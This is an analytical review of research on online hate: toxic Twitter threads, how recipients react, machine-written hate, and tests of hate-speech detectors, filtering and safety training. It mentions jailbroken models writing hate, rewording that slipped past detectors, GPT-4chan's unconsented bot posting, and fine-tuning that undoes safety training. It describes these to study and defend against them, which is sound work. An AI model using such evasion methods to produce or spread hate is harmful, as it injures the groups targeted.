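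Toxic conversations had more participants than others, with an average of 5.02 compared with 2.31. The paper's abstract also reports, misleadingly, that fewer individual users took part in them. That finding is based on the number of different users divided by the number of tweets, which was only 0.01 lower in toxic conversations. People in them were very slightly more likely to post more than once.

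The study's most striking result is that replies to a toxic tweet had an average toxicity of 0.91 (91% were toxic) when the first reply was toxic, and 0.03 when it was not. Much of this gap is an artefact. About 70% of toxic conversations had only two tweets, so in more than half of the conversations behind this result, the first reply was the only one. The averages must include that reply, since there was nothing else to measure, and a single reply always scores either 1 or 0. The first reply may still influence later replies in longer threads, but a fair test would leave it out of the average.

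In *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter*, Saveski, Roy and Roy (2021) avoided these problems by comparing individual posts with the replies to them. They collected 1.18 million conversations, containing 58.5 million tweets, that began with tweets by or mentioning either five American news outlets or candidates in the 2018 midterm elections. They left out direct replies to the opening tweet to study how the participants treated one another. In the news conversations, 30% of replies to toxic posts were toxic, compared with 18% of replies to other posts. In the election conversations, the figures were 27% and 16%.

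In the news conversations, strangers were more likely to answer toxic posts with toxic replies. When neither user followed the other, 30% of replies to toxic posts were toxic, compared with 22% to 24% when at least one followed the other. The rate was also lower when users had more connections in common. It was 20.6% if both followed 100 of the same accounts and 31.5% if they shared just one.

Saveski and colleagues suggest that people behave better when mutual acquaintances may be watching. Another explanation is that people tend to follow accounts they agree with, so they have less to quarrel about. The labels are also imprecise. Perspective's F1 for toxic tweets was 0.63 when measured against the majority view of three paid workers, who often disagreed with each other.

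The number of abusive replies a person gets may depend more on what they post than on who they are. *Will I Get Hate Speech?* (Alharthi, Alharthi and colleagues, 2025) trained models to predict how many abusive replies a tweet would receive, using only information available before it was posted. The tweet's content predicted the number well, and account details added nothing useful. This does not necessarily contradict the surveys, in which many people blame their race or gender for the abuse. Account details are a poor substitute for someone's ethnicity or religion, and the text of a tweet often reveals those anyway. The study also did not separate attacks on identity from other insults.

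### What recipients did next

Aleksandric, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2022) collected 79,799 English-language conversations, including replies to replies, between August and September 2021 for *Twitter Users' Behavioral Response to Toxic Replies*. A different user started each conversation, and 10,953 of these users had received at least one toxic reply from someone else. The researchers then tracked the users' accounts for nine weeks.

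| What the author did | Authors who received toxic replies | Other authors |
|---|---|---|
| Replied in the conversation | 60.3% | 47.4% |
| Wrote at least one toxic reply | 14.5% | 4.4% |
| Deleted the opening tweet | 1.8% | 2.4% |
| Made the account private | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Deactivated the account | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Unfollowed someone who had sent a toxic reply | 12.4% | not applicable |

(The paper gives 1% for deactivation among recipients, but its count of 51 authors works out at 0.5%.)

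About 31% of recipients showed none of the reactions the team measured. After adjusting for other factors, the team found no significant effect on whether recipients deleted the opening tweet, went private or deactivated their accounts. However, these comparisons used the accounts' status on the third day, so they would miss anyone who gradually withdrew over the following weeks, or who kept an account but stopped posting about a subject.

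The unfollowing figure has no baseline, because the other authors had no toxic replier to unfollow. People unfollow accounts all the time, and the team rechecked the lists about seven weeks after data collection began, so some of the 12.4% would have unfollowed the replier anyway.

Toxic replies may not have caused the higher rates of replying. People who received them had conversations about three times as long on average (15.9 tweets against 5.1), which gave them more to answer. After the team adjusted for length, authors replied less when a larger share of the direct replies was toxic, but more when a larger share of the replies further down the thread was toxic. A reply further down that is aimed at the author usually answers something the author has already written, so joining the argument could have attracted the abuse.

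Aleksandric and colleagues describe authors' toxic replies as revenge, but they also found that only 3.1% of the toxic replies by all authors directly answered a toxic comment. An author who swears at one person after being insulted by another may still be reacting to the insult, but many of these authors were probably just having heated arguments in which both sides were rude.

### Anger, anxiety and sadness

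*Sadness, Anger, or Anxiety* (Aleksandric, Pankaj and colleagues, 2023) used the same conversations to study emotions, which it measured with LIWC-22, a program that calculates the percentage of words in a text that belong to a category such as anger. One angry word in a 20-word tweet gives an anger score of 5. The program measures what people write, which can differ a good deal from what they feel.

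Authors who receive toxic replies differ from those who don't. They tend to have more followers, for instance. To make a fairer comparison, the team used propensity score matching. They first estimated each author's propensity score, which is the probability of receiving toxic replies given the characteristics of the author's account:

e(x) = P(T = 1 | X = x)

Here T is 1 if the author received toxic replies and 0 otherwise, and x stands for characteristics such as the account's age, its number of followers and whether it is verified. They then matched authors who had received toxic replies with authors who had similar scores but had not. Suppose two authors both have a score of 0.15, and only one of them received toxic replies. Based on their accounts, both were equally likely to receive them, so the accounts should not explain a difference in their emotions. Matching produced two groups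 of 7,205 conversations each.

In the matched groups, authors wrote with more anger, anxiety and sadness when more of the direct replies they received were toxic. The model's coefficient for anger was 0.576, so it predicts a 78% higher anger score (e^0.576 ≈ 1.78) for an author who received only toxic direct replies than for one who received no toxic ones. The corresponding increases are 25% for anxiety and 12% for sadness. Anger scores were low even in conversations with toxic replies, where they averaged 0.28 before matching, compared with 0.18 in other conversations, or about three angry words per thousand compared with two.

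Matching balances only the characteristics that go into the score. Two accounts with the same characteristics can match even if one posted a recipe and the other an opinion on immigration. The team reduced this problem by including the topic, the toxicity of the opening tweet and the shape of the conversation in the later model, but they had no measure of the author's mood. Someone already in a bad mood may post an irritable tweet, get irritable replies and stay irritable. The main comparison cannot rule this out, because it averages the author's emotions over the whole conversation, including anything written before the first toxic reply. For these reasons, the team claims only "causal associations".

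To account for timing, a second analysis used the 3,408 conversations in which the author wrote something after the first toxic reply, and adjusted for the emotions expressed before it. Sadness increased with the share of direct replies that were toxic, but anger and anxiety did not. *Users’ Behavioral and Emotional Response to Toxicity in Twitter Conversations* (Aleksandric, Saha Roy and colleagues, 2024), the later published version of this research, reports that both sadness and anger increased, so the finding about sadness is more consistent than the one about anger.

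More than half of the recipients wrote nothing after the first toxic reply, so this analysis leaves them out. They may include people who didn't care and people who were too upset to answer. The 2023 paper's summary table also lists the same average and maximum emotion scores before and after the first toxic reply. This is probably a mistake in the table, though it's possible the averages did not change.

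### Does it matter that a machine wrote the reply?

The main gap in this evidence is that none of these studies distinguishes replies written by people from replies written by programs. Neither Salehabadi and colleagues nor Aleksandric and colleagues describe removing bots, so programs may have posted some of the toxic replies. But the tweets date from 2020 and 2021, before fluent text generators were cheap and common, so people probably wrote most of them.

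The studies also observed Twitter without assigning anyone to receive abuse. Aleksandric and colleagues mention earlier experiments that exposed people to simulated cyberbullying. Random assignment would solve the problem of mood, because irritable people would be equally common in both groups. To find out what a machine adds, though, an experiment would have to vary who wrote the reply and, separately, who the reader thinks wrote it. That requires four groups:

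| | Reader believes a person wrote it | Reader believes a program wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | A | B |
| A program wrote it | C | D |

Comparing A and B would measure the effect of belief, since the text is the same. Comparing A and C would measure whether machine-written abuse is more or less hurtful as writing. Comparing only A and D would mix the two effects. Even a good experiment would probably understate the harm, because volunteers know they are in a study and no ethics board would approve real threats.

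For now, the evidence that automation makes the harm worse is indirect. The best reason to think so is volume. A person has to write each insult and eventually gets bored, but a program can go on for weeks at almost no cost. GPT-4chan posted thousands of messages in a day. Pew counts sustained harassment as severe. One operator can also run many accounts and make a private grudge look like public opinion. This may affect how people react, because Aleksandric and colleagues found in 2022 that a post's author was more likely to reply, and to reply toxically, when a larger share of the participants was toxic.

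Bots also have no reputation to protect, so if mutual acquaintances restrain people, as Saveski and colleagues suggest, that restraint doesn't apply to bots.

Automation could also concentrate abuse among fewer people. Saveski and colleagues found that toxic tweets came from many moderately toxic users, so banning the worst few would not have helped much. But Alharthi and colleagues cite a study of 21 million posts on the social network Gab, in which hateful users made up 0.67% of all users and wrote 26.8% of the posts. A platform full of bots might be more like Gab, with a few operators responsible for much of the abuse. Removing them would then help more, if the platform could find them.

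People may care less about an insult from a machine because nobody holds the opinion and a program can't come to their house. The low number of replies to Grok's posts suggests that people also engage less with a known chatbot. Obvious bots are easy to block or ignore, and a platform that knows an account is automated can limit how often it posts.

A simple calculation shows how these two considerations trade off. Suppose a program sends k times as many hateful replies as a person would, and each one does a fraction d less harm because readers discount it. The program does more harm in total if

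k(1 − d) > 1.

If readers discount machine-written abuse by 80%, a program does more total harm than a person once it sends more than five times as many replies, which a program can easily do.

The calculation assumes that the harm from each reply adds up, which is uncertain. Sadness increased with the share of toxic replies, but anxiety did not, and the evidence on anger is mixed. Automation makes it possible to send a hundred more insults to someone who has already received one, or to send one each to a hundred new people. If the first insult a person receives causes most of the harm, insulting a hundred new people adds much more harm.

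The discount also depends on readers knowing that they are dealing with a machine. Grok's account is plainly a chatbot's, but someone who builds a bot to abuse people has good reason to hide that it is a bot, and readers often miss the signs of machine-written text. For covert bots, d may be close to zero, so volume seems the stronger consideration. The answer is much less clear for openly labelled chatbots. A labelled chatbot can also do a different kind of harm, because some readers will trust its claims about a group more than those of an anonymous stranger.

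### The people who label the text

Studying hate also exposes data labelers to it. Saveski and colleagues paid workers to label 3,000 tweets, with three workers reading each one. They warned the workers about offensive content beforehand, and their university's ethics board approved the procedure. Workers earned 20 cents for every five tweets, so all 9,000 readings cost about $360 before fees.

That sample was random, so most of the tweets were probably harmless. People who label the output of a hate generator see a much higher proportion of hateful text. About a third of the HateBench outputs that Shen and colleagues labelled were hateful. Labellers also can't scroll past an insult as a Twitter user can, because they have to read it closely enough to decide what it means.

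None of these studies measured how the work affected labellers, so the case for protecting them rests on how abuse seems to affect its targets. The comparison is imperfect because labellers are not the people under attack, though those who belong to the insulted group may still feel attacked. Labellers also see far more abuse than most targets do.

Better labels usually require exposing more people to hate, because labellers often disagree and researchers ask several of them to read the same text. Becker and colleagues used a language model as the labeller, which spares people most of this reading but introduces the model's own errors. A reasonable compromise is for people to check a sample and the cases where automatic labels disagree, and to be free to stop at any time.

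### Whether to build and release hate generators

Researchers have built programs that produce hate for several reasons. Cao and Lee wanted more training data for detectors. Salehabadi wanted to show that generating hateful replies automatically was feasible, which is useful for a platform to know before someone tries it. Shen and colleagues wanted to find out whether detectors could recognise machine-written hate, which can't be fully tested with human-written examples.

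Restrictions on real data strengthen the case for synthetic text. Reddit and Twitter have both ended free access to the interfaces researchers used to collect posts, according to ADL's 2024 survey report. The Twitter studies described above depended on that kind of access, so they would now be hard to repeat with newer bots. Using synthetic text also avoids copying abuse aimed at real people into a dataset, where its targets might see it again.

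The objection to building a generator to train detectors is that anyone with a copy can use it to write abuse. Its developers cannot recall copies that other people have kept, as with GPT-4chan. The benefits can also be modest. HateGAN, for example, produced mostly small gains.

Some open-weight models already write hateful text readily, so defenders of release can argue that releasing a specialised generator no longer makes much difference. This argument is stronger now than it was in 2020, but researchers can also use general models to make test data, so they have less need to release a specialised generator. Releasing one would mainly help people who lack the skill or patience to get the same results from a general model.

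The dispute becomes easier to handle when researchers treat building, publishing and deploying as separate decisions. A team can describe its method and error rates without releasing the trained model. It can share examples through gated access, where approved applicants have said who they are and why they want the data, and agreed not to pass it on. Gating deters casual misuse, but it can't stop an approved user from leaking the files.

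Withholding data also hinders research. For instance, the refusals from HateBench were not published, which made it harder for Becker and colleagues to explain why their results differed. Refusals contain little that anyone could misuse, so researchers could normally publish that part of such a dataset without restrictions.

Deployment is much harder to justify. Kilcher's bots posted to people who had not agreed to take part and whose replies might have come from real anger or distress. Researchers can instead ask consenting readers, warned beforehand, to judge whether a machine's hateful reply fits a post, as Salehabadi's thesis did with paid workers. The reply then never has to reach the person it would insult.

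## Tests of detectors on machine-written hate

The detectors that Shen and colleagues tested with HateBench had mostly been trained on human-written posts, so it was unclear whether they would recognise machine-written hate speech.

### From a text to a decision

Most hate speech detectors are fine-tuned classifiers. Their developers take a language model that turns a text into an embedding, add a small final layer and train the result on thousands of labelled examples. In the usual design, which *xList-Hate* (2026) describes, the final layer reads one embedding, h, that stands for the whole text. It multiplies each number in h by a learned weight from the list w, adds up the products and a constant b, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

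score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

A total of 0.4 gives a score of about 0.60. The operator chooses a threshold, and the program flags every text that scores above it. It would flag this text at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7.

Lowering a detector's threshold catches more hate but also flags more harmless text. *Digital Guardians* (2025) tested detectors on reader comments from German online newspapers and found that Perspective worked best at a threshold of 0.38. At a threshold of 0.8, Perspective flagged 6 of the 1,592 comments and missed 323 of the 329 hateful ones.

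*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) explains that Jigsaw scaled Perspective's scores on a collection in which half the texts were toxic. Toxic comments are much rarer in real conversations, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of texts with that score are toxic.

The other common kind of detector is a general language model prompted with a policy. *SarcasTraps* (2026), a test of sarcastic hate in Turkish, gave GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 a definition of hate speech and asked for a yes-or-no label with a short justification. An operator can change the policy by rewriting the prompt, whereas a fine-tuned classifier needs new labelled examples. But moderators can't sort texts by score or adjust a threshold if the model only answers yes or no.

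Kumarage, Bhattacharjee and Garland (2024), in *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Combat Online Hate*, tried an even simpler prompt that asked whether a text was hateful. In autumn 2023, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 reached accuracy and F1 scores of 80% to 90% on the HateCheck test cases. Safety training sometimes made the models object to the text without answering, and the team counted those responses as "hateful".

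*From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) compared fine-tuning with prompting on the same 4-billion-parameter model. The fine-tuned version clearly outperformed the prompted one, and adding examples to the prompt did not help. In practice, though, prompted models are often far larger than fine-tuned classifiers.

### Eight detectors on HateBench

Shen and colleagues tested Perspective, OpenAI's free Moderation service, two versions of the open-source Detoxify and four frequently downloaded classifiers from Hugging Face. They used 7,838 machine-written texts, leaving out refusals. For comparison, they also ran the detectors on comments people posted on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube.

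| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1, all machine text | F1, GPT-3.5 text | F1, GPT-4 text | F1, human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TweetHate | 0.892 | 0.808 | 0.864 | 0.840 | 0.824 | 0.742 |
| Moderation | 0.807 | 0.896 | 0.852 | 0.905 | 0.658 | 0.632 |
| LFTW | 0.793 | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.844 | 0.710 | 0.660 |
| Perspective | 0.774 | 0.867 | 0.821 | 0.878 | 0.621 | 0.679 |
| HSBERT | 0.715 | 0.895 | 0.785 | 0.813 | 0.606 | 0.548 |
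| Detoxify (Original) | 0.724 | 0.858 | 0.782 | 0.782 | 0.598 | 0.595 |
| BERT-HateXplain | 0.704 | 0.814 | 0.755 | 0.773 | 0.613 | 0.558 |
| Detoxify (Unbiased) | 0.691 | 0.760 | 0.730 | 0.700 | 0.584 | 0.543 |

TweetHate had the best F1 score, but Moderation caught more of the hate, with more false alarms. Surprisingly, all eight detectors did better on machine text than on human text. When Shen and colleagues plotted the texts by their features, the human comments were more scattered and partly overlapped with the machine-written ones. Every prompt used to generate the machine texts also named an identity group, which probably made those texts easier to classify. The two collections differ in other ways too, such as who labelled them, so the gap may not be entirely due to whether a person or a machine wrote the text.

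Most detectors did much worse on GPT-4's text than on GPT-3.5's. Shen and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4's more varied vocabulary and harder-to-read writing, and to its use of profanity even when it was not being hateful. Profanity appeared in 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's. Perspective correctly labeled 81.5% of GPT-3.5's harmless texts as harmless, but only 46.3% of GPT-4's.

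The profanity explanation is the stronger one. The published figures imply that Perspective still caught about 98% of GPT-4's hateful texts, so its score fell because of false alarms. Shen and colleagues also suggest that GPT-4's text is harder because it differs more from human writing, but this is unlikely to be the main cause, since seven of the eight detectors did even worse on human text than on GPT-4's.

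Shen and colleagues conclude that detectors are less effective on text from newer models, but their evidence is mainly a comparison of two models from one company. TweetHate's score barely changed between those two models, and Perspective scored only 0.715 on text from OPT, which is older than both.

### Differences between identity groups

Perspective's F1 score on machine-written text ranged from 0.667 for texts about gay people to 0.933 for texts about Christians. On human-written text, it ranged from 0.619 for migrant workers to 0.847 for bisexual people. Perspective scored higher on texts about gay, lesbian and bisexual people than on texts about straight people when humans had written them, but lower when machines had.

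Shen and colleagues measured each word's influence on a detector by replacing one word at a time with a placeholder and recording how much the output changed. The most influential word for Perspective, Moderation and TweetHate was "gay", and several other names of groups ranked near the top. A detector that reacts to such words will flag harmless remarks about a group and may miss hateful replies that do not name a group.

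*Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited commercial moderation services and found that they flagged some texts about groups too often and others too rarely.

### What the replication changed

Becker and colleagues ran the same eight detectors on the original HateBench texts in 2026 and got similar results. TweetHate was again the best, with an F1 of 0.844, and Perspective scored 0.819. Detoxify (Unbiased) improved from 0.730 to 0.811, which they attributed to an update.

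Some of the differences between the two studies arise because they calculate F1 differently. Shen and colleagues report macro-averaged scores, while Becker and colleagues' scores match the F1 for hateful texts alone. On hateful texts alone, TweetHate's original F1 was 0.848, so its score hardly changed in the replication. Perspective's original scores were about 0.93 on GPT-3.5's text and 0.61 on GPT-4's, compared with 0.933 and 0.613 in the replication. Becker and colleagues report that every detector improved on GPT-3.5's text, but Perspective's improvement disappears when both studies use the same measure.

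The replication also says that detectors remain worse on text from newer models such as GPT-4 and GPT-5, but there is little evidence of this for the newest models. GPT-5-nano wrote nothing hateful in Becker and colleagues' test, so its texts can show false alarms but not missed hate.

The original paper did not state its thresholds, so Becker and colleagues had to work them out from the published data. In their own tests, TweetHate, LFTW and both versions of Detoxify gave similar scores across a wide range of thresholds, whereas HSBERT and BERT-HateXplain did well only within a narrow one. Becker and colleagues used whichever threshold gave each detector its best F1. A platform cannot do this with posts that nobody has labelled, so the published scores somewhat overstate how well the detectors would work in practice.

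With these thresholds, almost every detector wrongly flagged many texts about gay people. Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts but also flagged 508 harmless ones, including one by an author who was glad to be gay. The benchmark's design allows at most 486 machine-written texts per group, so these counts probably include human-written texts. The original results did not have this problem, and Becker and colleagues suspect that their choice of thresholds caused it.

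OpenAI has since replaced the Moderation model that Shen and colleagues tested. Its replacement, omni-Moderation, scored 0.838 on the original texts, the same as the old model in the replication. It ranked first on Becker and colleagues' newly generated texts, but another OpenAI model had labelled those, and the two models may classify texts in similar ways.

In both studies, deliberate rewording defeated most detectors most of the time. Becker and colleagues found that the original success rates were slightly too high, because 6 of the 120 test texts had passed Moderation before anyone changed them. On a fresh sample, the rates were about 6 percentage points lower. The newer moderation model was about 5 points more resistant than the old one.

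### Why most flags can be wrong

Almost half of the texts in HateBench were hateful. Hate is rare in ordinary replies, so even a detector with a low false-positive rate can flag more harmless replies than hateful ones.

Moderation's recall of 0.896 means it caught about 3,262 of the 3,641 hateful texts. With a precision of 0.807, it must also have flagged about 780 of the 4,197 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 18.6%. Suppose a platform receives 100,000 replies and 1% of them are hateful.

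| | Hateful replies | Other replies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 896 | about 18,400 | about 19,300 |
| Passed | 104 | about 80,600 | about 80,700 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Fewer than 5% of the flags would be right (896 / 19,300 ≈ 0.046). In general, if a share π of replies is hateful, recall is r and the false-positive rate is f, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

For half the flags to be right in this example, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 18.6% to about 0.9%.

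The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because HateBench's harmless texts are unusually hard to classify. All of them answer requests about an identity group, and just over half came from jailbroken models. Replies about everyday topics such as recipes would set off far fewer false alarms. On the other hand, hateful replies may make up less than the 1% that the example assumes.

In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested detectors under realistic conditions, using a random sample of 240,000 tweets from everything posted on Twitter over 24 hours in September 2022. Three people labelled each tweet, and on average 0.7% were hateful. They measured the detectors by average precision, which is roughly the precision averaged over all levels of recall. A detector that scored tweets at random would get about 0.7%.

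The detectors averaged 9.4% on these tweets, compared with 40% on existing research datasets and 87.2% on HateCheck-style test cases. Perspective's score for English fell from 95.1% on the test cases to 10.1% on the tweets. No detector reached 50% precision and 50% recall at the same time in any language or country. The tweets predate ChatGPT, so people presumably wrote nearly all of them, but the HateBench results give no reason to think that detectors do better on human-written text.

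The main cause of false alarms was offensive language that attacked no group. It was between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hate, depending on the language or country. Detectors also flagged tweets that mentioned hateful remarks without endorsing them, and replies that might have been hateful but that labellers could not judge without the earlier message.

Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, labelled a larger sample from the same day using Twitter's own policy and found that 0.29% of tweets were hateful. They also tested GPT-5.1, which is much stronger than any model in the 2024 study but still achieved high recall only with very low precision.

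The detectors were much better at ranking tweets than at classifying them as hateful or not. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% by score. If 290 of 100,000 tweets were hateful, moderators who read the 3,200 with the highest scores would find about 145 hateful ones, or one in every 22 they read, compared with one in 345 if they read at random. A detector can help moderators choose what to read first, even when it is too inaccurate to delete posts by itself.

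### Hate that sounds reasonable

In *SoftHateBench*, Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) tested detectors on what they call soft hate, which argues for blaming or excluding a group while sounding like common sense. They had language models turn each of 4,745 hateful posts from existing datasets into a calm argument that leads to the same hostile conclusion without stating it. They also made two subtler versions of every argument, one that refers to the group indirectly and one that also disguises the hostility.

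| Detectors | Original posts | Calm argument | Group indirect | Hostility veiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three fine-tuned classifiers | 57.3% | 16.8% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-5-mini | 87.3% | 53.1% | 33.9% | 37.2% |
| Four smaller open-weight models | 91.1% | 65.0% | 45.0% | 26.5% |
| Three guard models | 70.4% | 35.1% | 37.7% | 17.8% |
| Average of all twelve | 76.8% | 43.5% | 32.9% | 21.2% |

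The percentages are the share of hateful texts that each kind of detector caught. The fine-tuned classifiers caught almost none of the subtlest version, which suggests that they had learned to recognise hostile words. GPT-5-mini did best on that version but missed half. DeepSeek-V3.1 caught only 24.6% of it, although it had written the texts itself.

Su and colleagues did not test harmless texts, so a program that flagged everything would score 100%, and the table cannot show which detector is best. The small Gemma model scored higher than GPT-5-mini on the original posts and the calm arguments, perhaps only because it flags more text of every kind.

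Some of the texts may not be hateful. Three annotators checked 500 cases and accepted 85% of the calm arguments as valid soft hate, but only 64% of the subtlest versions. If the 64% share holds for the whole set, the detectors caught at most a third of the valid texts in the last column (21.2 / 64 ≈ 0.33). Detection therefore still declines, but by less than the raw rates indicate.

In another experiment, Su and colleagues gave three of the open-weight models the unstated step of the argument along with the text. Qwen3's detection rate on the subtlest version rose from 23.0% to 92.4%. They conclude that the models can recognise hostility but fail to work out the missing step. However, the added step is often a hostile statement about the group, so the experiment partly turns soft hate back into explicit hate.

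These results qualify the finding that fine-tuned classifiers beat prompted models. In the 2024 Twitter study, the best open-source classifiers had an average precision of 41.1% across all datasets, compared with 32.4% for a prompted model with 8 billion parameters. Classifiers seem to do better on the kinds of hate in their training data, while prompted models seem to do better on hate that takes some reasoning to recognise.

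### Languages with little training data

In *SEAHateCheck*, Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) adapted the HateCheck cases to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Translators and local experts adjusted the sentences and chose the target groups for each country. The team then prompted twelve language models to label the cases, and fine-tuned nine of them on social media posts in those languages. The table gives F1 scores as percentages for three of the twelve.

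| Model | Indonesian | Tagalog | Thai | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 89.0 | 82.6 | 80.2 | 87.6 |
| Gemma, as released | 80.4 | 77.3 | 76.6 | 83.1 |
| Gemma, fine-tuned | 81.7 | 80.3 | 82.3 | 88.7 |
| Ministral, as released | 66.5 | 66.0 | 68.8 | 75.2 |
| Ministral, fine-tuned | 56.5 | 65.6 | 66.9 | 80.1 |

Before fine-tuning, eight of the twelve models did worst on Tagalog, and the four strongest did worst on Thai. Ten did best on Vietnamese, although the paper's introduction describes it as a weak spot. Fine-tuning improved scores most in Tagalog, where several models had started with very low scores. It made many of the models worse in Indonesian, which Ng and colleagues blame on training data with far more harmless posts than hateful ones.

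The models handled open threats and slurs well in most languages. They did worst on counterspeech that quotes or refers to hate in order to condemn it, and also struggled with negated hateful statements. A detector that makes these mistakes will silence people who speak out against hate.

Short test sentences also make detectors look better than they are on real posts. In the 2024 Twitter study, the best detector for each language had an average precision of 23.1% across five European languages and 9.3% across Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. Hartmann and colleagues cite an example with a wider gap between languages, in which Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97.

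A shortage of labelled data is only part of the explanation. English has the most data, yet detectors did worse on English tweets than on French or Spanish ones. Across the twelve languages and countries in the 2024 study, detection was better where research datasets covered the groups that people actually attacked (a correlation of 0.76). Hate towards political groups, for instance, was common on Twitter but rare in the datasets. The amount of labelled data had no significant relationship with performance. Twelve cases is a small sample, but the results suggest that collecting more examples of the same kinds of hate will not help much.

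### The end of Perspective

Perspective was still running in early December 2026, less than a month before its closing date. Jigsaw stopped considering access requests in February and offers no help with moving to another tool.

Perspective's closure will make past results hard to check. Jigsaw sometimes retrained the model without publishing a record of the changes. When researchers rescored the RealToxicityPrompts collection with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so that researchers can still compare new detectors with Perspective after it closes.

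None of the obvious replacements solves these problems. Detoxify was trained on data that Jigsaw released, so it reflects Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service at any time. Downloaded open-weight guard models stay the same, but their results depend on the policy in the prompt, which researchers would also have to publish.

### Machine authorship and coordinated accounts

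A hate detector checks whether a text is hateful, while an authorship detector checks whether a person or a machine wrote it. An authorship detector would therefore flag a chatbot's polite answer about train times and pass a hateful message written by a person. It should also pass most replies from a retrieval system, because people wrote them.

Human readers are poor at recognising machine-written hate. Su and colleagues mixed 155 of their generated texts with 155 real examples of soft hate from X and asked annotators to tell them apart. They were right 57.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Pagan and colleagues' classifiers did better, but on ordinary replies.

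Even 80% accuracy would not be enough to act on. Suppose that machines write 5,000 of 100,000 replies and a classifier correctly classifies 80% of each kind. It flags 4,000 machine replies and 19,000 human ones, so only 17% of its flags are right. Many of the machine replies would also be harmless, including translations and answers from openly labelled chatbots.

Coordination happens between accounts, so a single text may not show it. Shen and colleagues call their rewording experiments "hate campaigns", but the experiments tested one text at a time and involved no accounts. They cite research on organised raids on the streaming site Twitch, in which 98% of the messages attacked people's identity. To detect such a raid, a platform could look for accounts that converge on the same target within minutes or post faster than a person could. Platforms have the necessary records of users' histories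 and connections, but outside researchers usually don't.

The 2026 Twitter study includes some evidence on such signals, though it mostly concerns scams and pornography. Among accounts that had posted either, the ones Twitter later suspended had a median of 22 followers and had posted 50 other tweets that day, compared with a median of 630 followers and 14 other tweets for those it did not suspend. Similar signals might expose a network of hateful bots, but the study did not test this, and a high posting rate does not prove that accounts are working together.

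## Tests of safeguards in models, search indexes and platforms

Suppose a user tags a public chatbot under a stranger's post and asks for a reply that demeans the stranger's religion. The developer may have made that reply less likely months earlier by choosing what text to train the model on and teaching it to refuse such requests. The developer can also check the request, the texts the chatbot looks up and the finished answer. After those checks, only the platform can stop the reply from reaching the stranger.

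### Filtering the training data

A model trained on less abuse should generate less of it. Developers therefore delete training text that contains banned words, scores high on a toxicity classifier or comes from blacklisted websites, or they keep only text that resembles a trusted source such as Wikipedia. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports and found that most developers no longer publish enough detail for anyone to repeat their filtering.

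Stranisci and Hardmeier also applied seven filters to samples of web pages and counted how many mentions of named people each one removed. A list of banned words removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. A small toxicity classifier removed 0.9% and 0.3%, respectively. Filters that select text resembling a trusted source affected men more. The stricter of these removed 45% of the mentions of Western men and 33% of those of Western women. These results conflict with Stranisci and Hardmeier's conclusion that filtering affects women most. The count also covers only people with an entry in Wikidata, so it is weak evidence of how filters treat text by or about ordinary members of a group.

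Developers can also rewrite toxic passages in training text while keeping the rest of their content. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that models trained on the rewritten text were much less toxic but wrote slightly less well.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that filtering can backfire. A language model represents a concept roughly as a direction in its internal lists of numbers. If it has seen few toxic examples, the direction for toxicity may overlap with those for unrelated concepts. Li and colleagues measure the overlap for concept i as

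Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j,

where each v has length 1, so this is the largest cosine similarity with any other concept, ignoring the sign. An operator can steer a model by pushing its internal numbers away from the toxic direction as it writes. The more that direction overlaps with others, the more steering damages the model's other abilities.

To test this, they trained models with 1 billion parameters on the same clean text plus varying amounts of 4chan posts. The table gives the toxicity of the models' responses to two sets of prompts, scored from 0 to 100, and the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text.

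| Training text and steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean, strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan, strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

The drop to 2.6 is impressive, but it came with a rise in loss from 2.62 to 3.23, which means that the model is about as uncertain at each step as if it had 84% more words to choose from (e^0.61 ≈ 1.84). Models with a similar loss make a fairer comparison. With medium steering, the 4chan model is far less toxic than the strongly steered clean model on ToxiGen, but very slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts.

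The method also depends on the operator keeping steering on. Without steering, the 4chan model is the more toxic of the two, so the argument is stronger for a company that runs its model on its own servers than for one that lets anyone download it.

### Safety training and Optimus

Safety training can work very well on direct requests for hate. GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS produced no hateful text, but most outputs from Mistral's model contained it. Later training can undo safety training. A company that adapts a chatbot to its customers may train it on old conversations, some of them abusive, and an attacker can deliberately add more abusive ones.

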